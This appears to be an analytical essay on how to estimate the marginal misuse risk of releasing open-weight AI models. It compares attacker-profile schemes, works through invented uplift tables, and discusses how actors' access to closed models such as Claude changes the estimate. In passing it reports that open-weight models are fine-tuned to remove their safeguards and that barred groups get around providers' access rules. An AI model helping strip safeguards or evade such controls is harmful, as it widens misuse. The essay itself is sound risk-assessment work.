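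An analyst builds a profile by choosing a tier, or range of tiers, for each attribute. One of Zhang's examples is a radicalised graduate researcher who works alone, can use a university laboratory, has less than $1,000 and has been planning for months. Zhang writes this as [S2, P3, C1, I2, F1, T4], with a letter for each attribute and a number for each tier. The researcher already knows the science, so Zhang suggests using participants with doctoral training to test how well a model helps with planning. Another example is a group of five criminals with better AI skills and more money but little knowledge of their targets. For this group, Zhang would test how much a model speeds up research on targets.

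The tiers are easy to misapply. Zhang describes the graduate researcher as having little experience beyond ordinary chatbots, but S2 is the tier for people who run models themselves. The difference is important for an open-weight release because someone who can use only a chatbot gets nothing from downloadable weights until somebody else hosts the model.

Zhang wants developers to publish these profiles before testing and then report how each test matched them. Outside auditors would check both the profiles and the reports. This would make it harder for a company to choose a convenient attacker after seeing the results.

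### Does a profile include access to closed models?

Access to closed models isn't one of Zhang's six attributes, and no tier depends on whether a provider would accept the attacker as a customer. Zhang mentions closed models under the money attribute, giving a Claude subscription, which starts at $20 a month, as an example of what someone with less than $1,000 can buy. For the lowest tier of technical sophistication, Zhang also assumes that the attacker types prompts into "existing interfaces", but doesn't consider whether those services are open to that person.

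The infrastructure attribute comes closest to covering access. Zhang distinguishes attackers who own what they use from those who rely on restricted resources that a third party can take away. An account with a closed model can also be taken away, but Zhang's examples of restricted resources are things like university laboratories, regulated materials and administrators' privileges on a computer system, not AI accounts.

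Zhang's scheme gives identical profiles to two hacking teams with the same skills, staff, equipment, budget and deadline, even if one works in a country that every major provider serves and the other works in Iran. The first team can buy a Claude subscription, while the second has to find a way around the rules.

The six attributes in Zhang's profiles describe what an attacker knows and owns without any help from AI. This is only part of the attacker's baseline, because it leaves out the AI models the attacker already has. Zhang warns that without a shared description of the attacker, each assessment of marginal risk is "measuring a delta against a different zero". Zhang designed the scheme so that others could add attributes, and access to closed models could be a seventh.

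### The four tiers of Concordia AI and Z.AI

Tse and colleagues divide actors into four tiers (ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors), which differ mainly in what people can do with a model's weights. Ordinary users run the model with existing software and try published methods for bypassing its refusals. Well-resourced actors have expertise, private data and computing power.

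An open release reaches all four tiers at once, so ordinary users can run copies whose safeguards a professional team has removed. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. An analyst who tests what ordinary users could do with the original model would therefore underestimate the risk they pose. Tse and colleagues recommend treating an open model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, partly because its developer can't choose who gets it.

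The assessments recommend estimating marginal risk by comparing a release with existing tools and closed models, and note that most evaluations still don't do this systematically. They don't vary the comparison between tiers of actor or within a tier, where access can differ just as much. An ordinary user in Tehran and one in Toronto belong to the same tier, but only the one in Toronto can openly sign up for ChatGPT.

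In their framework, Tse and colleagues also ask developers to consider the "deployment environment", which includes local regulation and who the users are. They use the term for the setting in which people run the released model, not for the other models those people can access, although an analyst could record regional blocks under it.

### RAND's five levels

RAND published a scheme in 2024 to help AI companies protect their model weights from theft. It ranks attacks by the resources behind them.

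| Level | People | Time | Budget, up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateur attempts | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 |
| 2. Professional opportunistic efforts | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| 3. Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million |
| 4. Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million |
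| 5. Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion |

The scheme is still in use. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same five levels to the theft of research ideas, and Google DeepMind's safety policy refers to level 3.

The levels describe operations, so the same intelligence agency can appear at more than one level. It might assign 1,000 people to its most important target and 100 to a routine one. The routine operations may matter more for an open-weight release, because a leading agency can run more than 100 of them a year.

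RAND combines funding, expertise, staff, infrastructure and access into a single scale, which it acknowledges is a simplification. "Access" here means access to the organisation under attack, such as an employee's login, not access to AI accounts.

Each level of RAND's scale includes all the abilities of the levels below it. That is reasonable for money and staff, but access to closed models doesn't rise with resources the way they do. A hobbyist in Ohio can open a ChatGPT account in minutes, while OpenAI's rules exclude a North Korean hacking unit with a budget of millions. An analyst who added closed-model access to the scale would be assuming that the unit has whatever access the hobbyist has. This may often be true in practice, since well-funded organisations have used Claude very heavily despite Anthropic's rules. But it depends on how well providers enforce their rules, which can change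 from month to month.

RAND also notes that analysts often judge how hard an attack is by what it would cost to buy or develop the tools, such as $500,000 for a way to run code through the Chrome browser. A state that stockpiled such tools years ago has a different baseline, because it pays far less for each new attack. An AI model that finds browser flaws would also add less for that state than for a gang starting from nothing.

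### Skill and baseline in the calculation

An attacker's skill, money and time affect whether testers should fine-tune a model, which software they should connect to it and how many attempts they should allow. The attacker's baseline, which is what they could do without the model, determines what to subtract from the result.

The number of attempts can greatly affect an attacker's chance of success. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss-120b would need 367 attempts at a professional-level hacking challenge to have a 75% chance of solving it. A well-funded team privately searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts, but it would probably set off alarms if it tried 367 times on a live network. So *m*, the chance of success with the new model, depends on the attacker's budget and method as well as on the model.

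A trial from March 2026, which Zhang summarises, specified both skill and baseline. Researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley gave one group of novices several leading AI models, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, while a similar group had only internet search. The novices with AI were about four times as accurate on biosecurity questions. Because the second group had no AI model, the trial doesn't measure what a new open-weight model would add for a novice who already uses Claude, or for one who can't use Claude but has downloaded DeepSeek's R1.

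The next table uses invented numbers to vary skill and access separately. The skilled team can fine-tune open models and the novice can't. Neither has a model of its own.

| | New open model (*m*) | Closed model (*c*) | Older open model (*o*) | Uplift with full closed access | Uplift with no closed access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled team | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Novice | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.04 |

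The answer depends on both the attacker's skill and its access to closed models. It is 0.05 for a skilled attacker with closed access, 0.10 for a skilled attacker without it, and 0.04 for a less skilled attacker without it.

Testers also have to account for a team's skill when scoring both the new model and the older one, because a team that can fine-tune one can fine-tune the other. Suppose testers fine-tune only the new model, so the older one scores 0.20, as published, instead of 0.30. The skilled team's uplift without closed access then appears to be 0.20, double the true figure. Its uplift with closed access is still 0.05, because the closed model was its best existing tool either way. The mistake therefore overstates the risk the release adds from barred actors without changing the estimate for account holders.

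### What OpenAI's comparison shows for an actor without closed access

In OpenAI's 2025 tests of gpt-oss-120b, the choice of baseline affects the conclusion. Wallace and colleagues had a well-funded expert attacker in mind when they decided how to train the model. For biology, they trained it to search the web while answering questions and to find errors that o3 had inserted into published laboratory procedures. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 practice hacking challenges.

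They also assumed that the attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. This is partly an assumption about the baseline, since it means *d*, the chance of success with the attacker's own model, is lower than *m*. The assumption is reasonable for a criminal gang, but not for a Chinese agency that can get a comparable model from a domestic developer.

The three open-weight models in the comparison were DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. Wallace and colleagues didn't run every model on every test.

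| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge about biological threats | One point higher | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Lower | Slightly higher than R1-0528 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished procedures | Lower | Significantly higher |
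| SecureBio's biology tests | About the same | About 3 to 5 points higher than R1-0528 with web browsing |
| Professional hacking challenges | Lower | Not tested |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Both failed unless given hints | Not tested |

For an actor with no closed access, only the last column is relevant. In biology, the small gain it shows is clearest in troubleshooting.

Wallace and colleagues didn't fine-tune the rival models, but they partly made up for this by also testing Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial service that appears to run DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing. That gave them some idea of what R1 could do with better tools, though it isn't the same as fine-tuning R1 themselves.

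A less skilled actor would have used gpt-oss as OpenAI released it. Without fine-tuning or web browsing, a rival open model scored as well or nearly as well on most of the biology tests. A less skilled actor without access to closed models would therefore have gained little on those tests from the release, and less than a skilled team that could fine-tune gpt-oss but otherwise had only unmodified rival models.

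In cybersecurity, o3 was the only other model tested, so the study can't show what gpt-oss added for an actor without access to closed models. If R1 was much worse at hacking than gpt-oss, the release could have substantially improved the capabilities of hackers barred from closed models, and a comparison with o3 would not show that.

Wallace and colleagues used only o3 because OpenAI had judged that even its best released models were well below its threshold for dangerous hacking ability, and gpt-oss did no better than o3. A model that can't carry out an attack can't help anyone else do so, whatever else they have. This argument applies to every actor, but only while models are weak. Kimi K3 has completed a whole simulated attack, so the developer of a model like it would also need to run the same hacking tests on older open models to know what the release adds for someone who has only those.

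## Should marginal risk be estimated separately for each type of actor?

A pooled estimate of marginal risk is a single figure that assumes every attacker has the same tools before a release. An actor-specific estimate uses the tools that one type of attacker has. Separate estimates take more work and rely on more guesses, but they are worth making when one group's access to closed models could change whether a developer should publish the weights.

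### Adding up the risk from each type of actor

Separate estimates can still produce one total:

*total added risk = the sum, over all types of actor, of number of actors × harm per success × marginal uplift*

Marginal uplift comes from the formula for a single actor, and the sum assumes that each actor makes one attempt.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a release could help two types of attacker. A thousand low-resource criminals each do 1 unit of harm if they succeed. The release raises each criminal's chance of success by 0.01, with or without access to closed models, because those models refuse most of their requests. Five state hacking groups each do 50 units of harm if they succeed. The release raises each group's chance of success by 0.10 if it has no access to a closed model, but has no effect if it has full access to one.

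| Type of actor | Number | Harm per success | Uplift | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource criminals | 1,000 | 1 | 0.01 | 10 |
| State groups with no closed model | 5 | 50 | 0.10 | 25 |
| Total | | | | 35 |

A pooled estimate that assumes everyone can use a closed model sets the state groups' uplift to zero and reports 10 instead of 35.

But 10 is correct if the state groups have equally good models of their own, because the release adds nothing for them, whatever their access to closed models. If three of the five groups get such a model from a domestic developer and the other two have nothing comparable, the total is 20.

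The pooled estimate is also nearly right if the groups usually get around the closed providers' rules. With usable access of *q*, the five groups together add 25 × (1 − *q*). If *q* is 0.9, roughly the value for a well-funded organisation in mid-2026, they add 2.5 and the total is 12.5.

The sum leaves out the added harm from attackers who make more attempts without succeeding more often. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) includes this factor by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage. Suppose the release lets each state group attack two targets instead of one, with an unchanged 35% chance of success each time. The uplift per attempt is zero, but the expected harm rises by 5 × 50 × 0.35, or 87.5 units, more than three times the 25 in the table. Access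 to closed models also affects this increase, since a group with a reliable Claude account may already have expanded its operations.

Murray and colleagues built nine models of different kinds of cyberattack, and in seven of them the AI systems of the time raised the estimated risk. Neither low-level nor high-level attackers consistently benefited more from AI, so an analyst can't assume which type of actor will account for most of the added risk.

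Their baseline is an attacker who uses little or no AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which describes the method in general terms, uses the same baseline. To judge a single open release, an analyst would have to set a separate baseline for each type of attacker that includes the AI tools that type has now.

### What an average hides

In the invented example, the state groups make up 0.5% of the attackers but account for 71% of the added risk. An analyst who estimates every uplift correctly but then averages across all 1,005 attackers gets an uplift of 0.0104, barely above the criminals' 0.01, and a harm per success of 1.24. Multiplying the two averages together and by the number of attackers gives a total of about 13 instead of 35. This total is too low because the attackers who gain most from the release also do the most harm.

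A pooled estimate can also mislead a developer about which precautions work. Bengio and colleagues report that removing a model from sites such as Hugging Face significantly hinders many casual malicious users, but motivated actors can still find copies elsewhere. Suppose removals halve the criminals' uplift and leave the state groups' uplift unchanged. The added risk falls from 35 to 30, but the pooled estimate of it falls from 10 to 5. The developer therefore believes the removals have halved the risk, when they have reduced it by one-seventh.

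If a developer learns after an open release that state groups had much less access to closed models than it assumed, it can only be more careful with its next release. But the mistake matters less with time, because the old release adds no further risk once someone publishes a better open model.

Some people would accept this risk and wait for evidence of harm. The Astral Codex Ten post *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that governments rarely prepare for a threat but react strongly after the first attack. According to the post, AI will probably make bioterrorism twice as effective before making it a thousand times as effective, so a small attack would probably come first and prompt a ban. The post acknowledges that AI might improve too quickly for a small attack to come first.

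This argument applies better to criminals and terrorists, whose attacks people usually notice, than to state espionage, which can go undiscovered for years. A late ban also wouldn't remove the models attackers had already downloaded.

Separate estimates are also easier for other people to check. The claim that "closed models already do this" is hard to test unless the developer specifies for whom. If the developer states an assumption that five state groups can use a leading closed model 90% of the time, a provider with records of those groups could confirm or dispute it. Zhang compares stating such assumptions before testing to the pre-analysis plans of medical trials, in which researchers commit to a method before they see the results. Murray and colleagues publish their numbers for a similar reason, so that experts who disagree with the total can find the exact figure they disagree about.

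### One release reaches everyone

A developer can't choose who gets the weights, so it has only one decision to make and needs a single risk figure. Adding the separate estimates for each type of actor gives that figure, which can be very different from a pooled estimate.

The developer also has options between publishing and withholding a model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes tiers of release, under which most models could stay open to everyone. For a model above a set safety threshold, the developer could restrict downloads to credentialed researchers, as the medical database UK Biobank does with its data, or let outsiders work with the model without receiving the weights. Tse and colleagues recommend similar restrictions for models in a middle category of risk, and cite Zhipu's staged release of GLM-5.3 as an example.

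Separate estimates help a developer choose how to release a model. Restricting downloads to researchers would keep the weights from most criminals, but it would be less reliable against state groups, which are better able to steal the weights from a university or recruit someone who has them. A developer worried mainly about state groups might prefer to keep the weights private and offer the model through an API.

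Attackers also share altered models, so the criminals' gain depends partly on what more skilled people do. If a copy without safeguards raised the criminals' uplift from 0.01 to 0.03, their contribution to the added risk would rise from 10 to 30, and the total would rise from 35 to 55.

Attackers can share modified versions of an open-weight model, so an analyst can estimate each type of actor's uplift using the best version likely to reach it, which may not be the one the developer published. Sharing reduces the differences in skill between attackers, but it doesn't give barred groups access to closed models such as Claude, so those differences in access remain.

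### Secret access and false precision

A more serious difficulty is that nobody outside an intelligence service knows which models it uses. An open-weight developer can't see Anthropic's records of banned accounts either, so any value it chooses for *q* is partly a guess. But a pooled estimate that counts closed models as available to everyone also relies on a guess, that *q* equals 1.

Detailed attacker profiles can make guesses look like measurements. Zhang's six attributes of an attacker allow 12,500 combinations, and adding a seventh for whether the attacker has access to closed models would double that to 25,000. No one could estimate the number of attackers, the harm and the uplift for each combination.

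Marginal risk is difficult to estimate even for one scenario. Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate how AI would change the risk from one kind of attack. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about probabilities. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures for now.

Uplift may not be the largest source of error in the sum. If a successful state attack did 500 units of harm instead of 50, the state groups would add 250 units instead of 25, a bigger change than any value of *q* could cause. A pooled estimate of total harm also needs the number of attackers and the harm per attack, so it is open to the same error.

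Two or three types of actor will often be enough. An analyst could separate attackers with access to a good closed model, those with a comparable model of their own, and those with neither, and divide a group further only if its members differ greatly in the harm they could do.

Dividing actors into more types also lets a developer hide risk if it compares each type with a limit separately. Suppose the limit is 8 units of marginal risk per type, and five state groups each add 5 units. The groups exceed the limit if they count as one type, because together they add 25, but they all pass if the developer treats each group as its own type, even though the release is the same. The limit therefore has to apply to the total.

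### Four decision rules

The table applies four possible rules to the example.

| Rule | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled estimate that assumes full access for everyone | 10 | Misses state groups that lack access |
| Judge the release by the actor that gains most | Uplift of 0.10 | Ignores how many such actors there are and how much harm they do |
| Weighted sum, with *q* at 0.9 for the state groups | 12.5 | Needs a good estimate of *q* |
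| Range, with *q* at 1 and then at 0 | 10 to 35 | May not settle the decision |

A single pooled estimate is the simplest rule, and it works when attackers have similar tools. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* compares marginal risk with a European transport rule that a new system should add no more risk than existing ones. A new train can be compared with the trains already running because the same passengers could take either, but attackers don't all have the same choice of AI models.

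Judging a release by the actor that gains most suits harms so severe that a single success would be a catastrophe, because the number of attackers matters less. The analyst also doesn't have to estimate that number. For ordinary crime this rule is too strict, because almost any useful model greatly helps somebody who had nothing before. A lone hobbyist who gains 0.30 and could do 1 unit of harm adds only 0.3 units of risk, but would count for more under this rule than all five state groups.

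A **weighted sum** gives the most accurate total of any rule when its inputs are reliable. It also suffers the most from a poor estimate of access, because the developer gets a single figure that looks exact and doesn't show how much it depends on *q*.

An analyst can find the range of total marginal risk by calculating it twice, once as if every actor had full access to a closed model and once as if none did. If actors use only the best tool they have, better access to a closed model never increases what they gain from an open one. The first calculation therefore gives the lowest possible total, and the second gives the highest.

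Comparing the range with the most added risk a developer will accept shows whether separate estimates are needed:

| Most added risk the developer will accept | Decision at a total of 10 | Decision at a total of 35 | Could access change the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Withhold | Withhold | No |
| 20 | Publish | Withhold | Yes |
| 40 | Publish | Publish | No |

The developer needs no further analysis if its limit is 5 or 40. With a limit of 20, the decision changes when the state groups' *q* is 0.6, so the analyst only has to judge whether these groups can use a closed model more or less than 60% of the time.

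At the rough value of 0.9, the total is 12.5 and the developer can publish. But suppose two of the five groups never let an outside company see their work, so their *q* is effectively zero. Those two then add 10 and the other three add 1.5, which brings the total to 21.5, just above the limit. The decision then depends on how secretive the groups are, so the analyst knows to look for evidence of that.

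The range covers only uncertainty about access. If the state groups might have equally good models of their own, the analyst should also calculate that case, which gives 10 at both ends of the range.

The total can also be higher with access to closed models than without it if open and closed models work better together. If the state groups gained 0.15 with a closed model and 0.10 without one, as in the earlier example of combined models, the total would be 47.5 with full access and 35 with none. Some types of actor may gain more with access and others without it, so an analyst who expects attackers to combine models should try the values with and without access for each type separately.

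### When closed providers change their rules

The marginal risk of an open-weight model can rise even if the model stays the same. If closed providers tighten their checks, barred actors lose access and have more to gain from an open release.

The next table shows the expected harm from the five state groups. It uses the invented chances of success from the earlier example: 0.35 with the closed model, 0.30 with the new open one and 0.20 with the older open one.

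| Closed providers' checks | Harm if the developer withholds the model | Harm if it publishes | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (*q* = 0.9) | 83.75 | 86.25 | 2.5 |
| Strict (*q* = 0.4) | 65 | 80 | 15 |

Including the 10 units from criminals, the release adds 12.5 units of risk under weak checks and 25 under strict ones. A developer that accepts at most 20 units would publish the model in the first case and withhold it in the second.

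If the developer publishes, the state groups do less harm under strict checks (80 units) than under weak ones (86.25), even though the marginal risk of publishing is higher under strict checks.

The open release also makes the checks less useful. Moving from weak to strict checks prevents 18.75 units of harm without the release, but only 6.25 with it. Closed providers would still spend as much on the checks and lose as many honest customers.

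This dependence means an open-weight developer benefits when closed providers enforce their rules badly, because its own release then appears to add less risk. A closed provider could make a competitor's release look more dangerous by tightening its own checks, though this would be expensive if it drove away paying customers.

Governments can change the baseline too. *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI also held back its latest release when the US government cut off Anthropic's strongest models in June 2026, and that China may consider its own limits, according to Reuters. If China stopped its companies from publishing weights, barred actors would be left with older open models, and the next American open release would add more to their capabilities.

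Other open-weight developers can also lower the marginal risk of a release. Özcan and colleagues describe how Anthropic judged in 2025 that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek published the weights of an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks, though those scores don't show that R1 was equally dangerous. Once a capable model is public, publishing a similar one adds less harm, so withholding it also prevents less.

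### The July 2026 exchange over open weights

Suppose a closed provider tightens its checks, and an open-weight model that would have passed a marginal-risk assessment now fails it. Either the open-weight developer withholds the model or the public accepts more risk. Two statements from July 2026 offer arguments for each side, though neither discusses this case.

Nvidia, Meta, Google, OpenAI and many other companies signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated July 24. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the release of Kimi K3 prompted the letter, which urged the US government not to restrict open-weight models.

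The signatories accept that a developer can't control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argue that prohibition is the wrong response, because defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and because closed models can be breached or misused as well. They add that relying on a few closed providers creates "single points of failure". They want protections that respond to demonstrated harms and don't assume that closed systems are safer.

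These arguments support protecting open-weight developers from changes in other companies' policies. If every new identity check at Anthropic raised the standard for open releases, a few closed providers would influence what their competitors could publish. A small developer might spend months preparing a model and then have to withhold it because of another company's decision, which it couldn't predict or appeal.

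OpenAI and Google, two of the signatories, publish open weights but also bar whole countries from their closed models, which raises the marginal risk of every open release, including their own. Other signatories profit from wider use of open models because they sell chips or host the models.

The letter's case for defenders also depends on the baseline. If closed models already give everyone a capability, an open release adds little of it for attackers or defenders, though defenders still gain privacy, lower costs and freedom from refusals. An assessor who assumes that attackers already have a closed model but defenders don't will make almost any release look beneficial. Actor-specific estimates should therefore cover defenders too, because a hospital that can't get into a vetted programme may gain much more from an open model than a large security company that is already in one.

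Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on July 27 in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*. He denies ever advocating a ban and calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wants to keep powerful chips from China, stop large-scale copying of American models, and require safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed.

Amodei's main worry is that authoritarian governments will build models more powerful than American ones and use them for military dominance or repression. Amodei considers it "irrelevant" to this danger whether those governments publish the weights, and thinks the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret for its army and security services. This matches the case in which the state groups have equally good models of their own and the release adds only 10.

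Amodei's argument fits China much better than North Korea, which has no comparable model. He lists misuse for cyberattacks and biological attacks as a separate, secondary concern, and doesn't distinguish governments that can build a leading model from those that can only download one. The latter account for most of the difference between a single estimate of marginal risk for all actors and separate estimates for each type.

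Amodei argues that open models may carry more misuse risk because guardrails are hard to apply and the models can't be withdrawn. That is a reason for the open-weight developer to bear the consequence when closed providers adopt stricter checks. A closed provider can reverse its policy next month, but a release is permanent, so the developer should consider the access attackers actually have when it publishes.

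Amodei also disputes that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while defending against it could take years. He wants testing before release to settle such questions.

Tests can measure what a model does, but not which other models a North Korean hacking group already uses, so a regulator with excellent test results would still have to choose a baseline. Zhang also quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

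Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the answer. The Next Web describes vetted access, such as the Glasswing programme, as Anthropic's alternative to publishing weights. If regulators measured open releases against the access that barred actors actually have, Anthropic's access checks would make its competitors' releases look riskier. Amodei says that protecting American AI companies from competition has never been the goal.

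Measuring the risk is separate from deciding who bears the burden. The measurement should use attackers' real access, since what a hacking group gains from a model doesn't depend on which company is to blame for the gap. A regulator could then share the burden by other means, such as requiring closed providers to disclose how long barred groups typically keep their access, because those providers set much of the baseline and hold the best records of it.

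It could also fix the baseline on a set date, so that a developer halfway through testing wouldn't fail because of another company's new policy. This would make the rules more predictable but somewhat less safe. In the example, if closed providers moved from weak to strict checks the day after that date, the developer could publish a model that added 25 units of risk because its assessment had estimated only 12.5.
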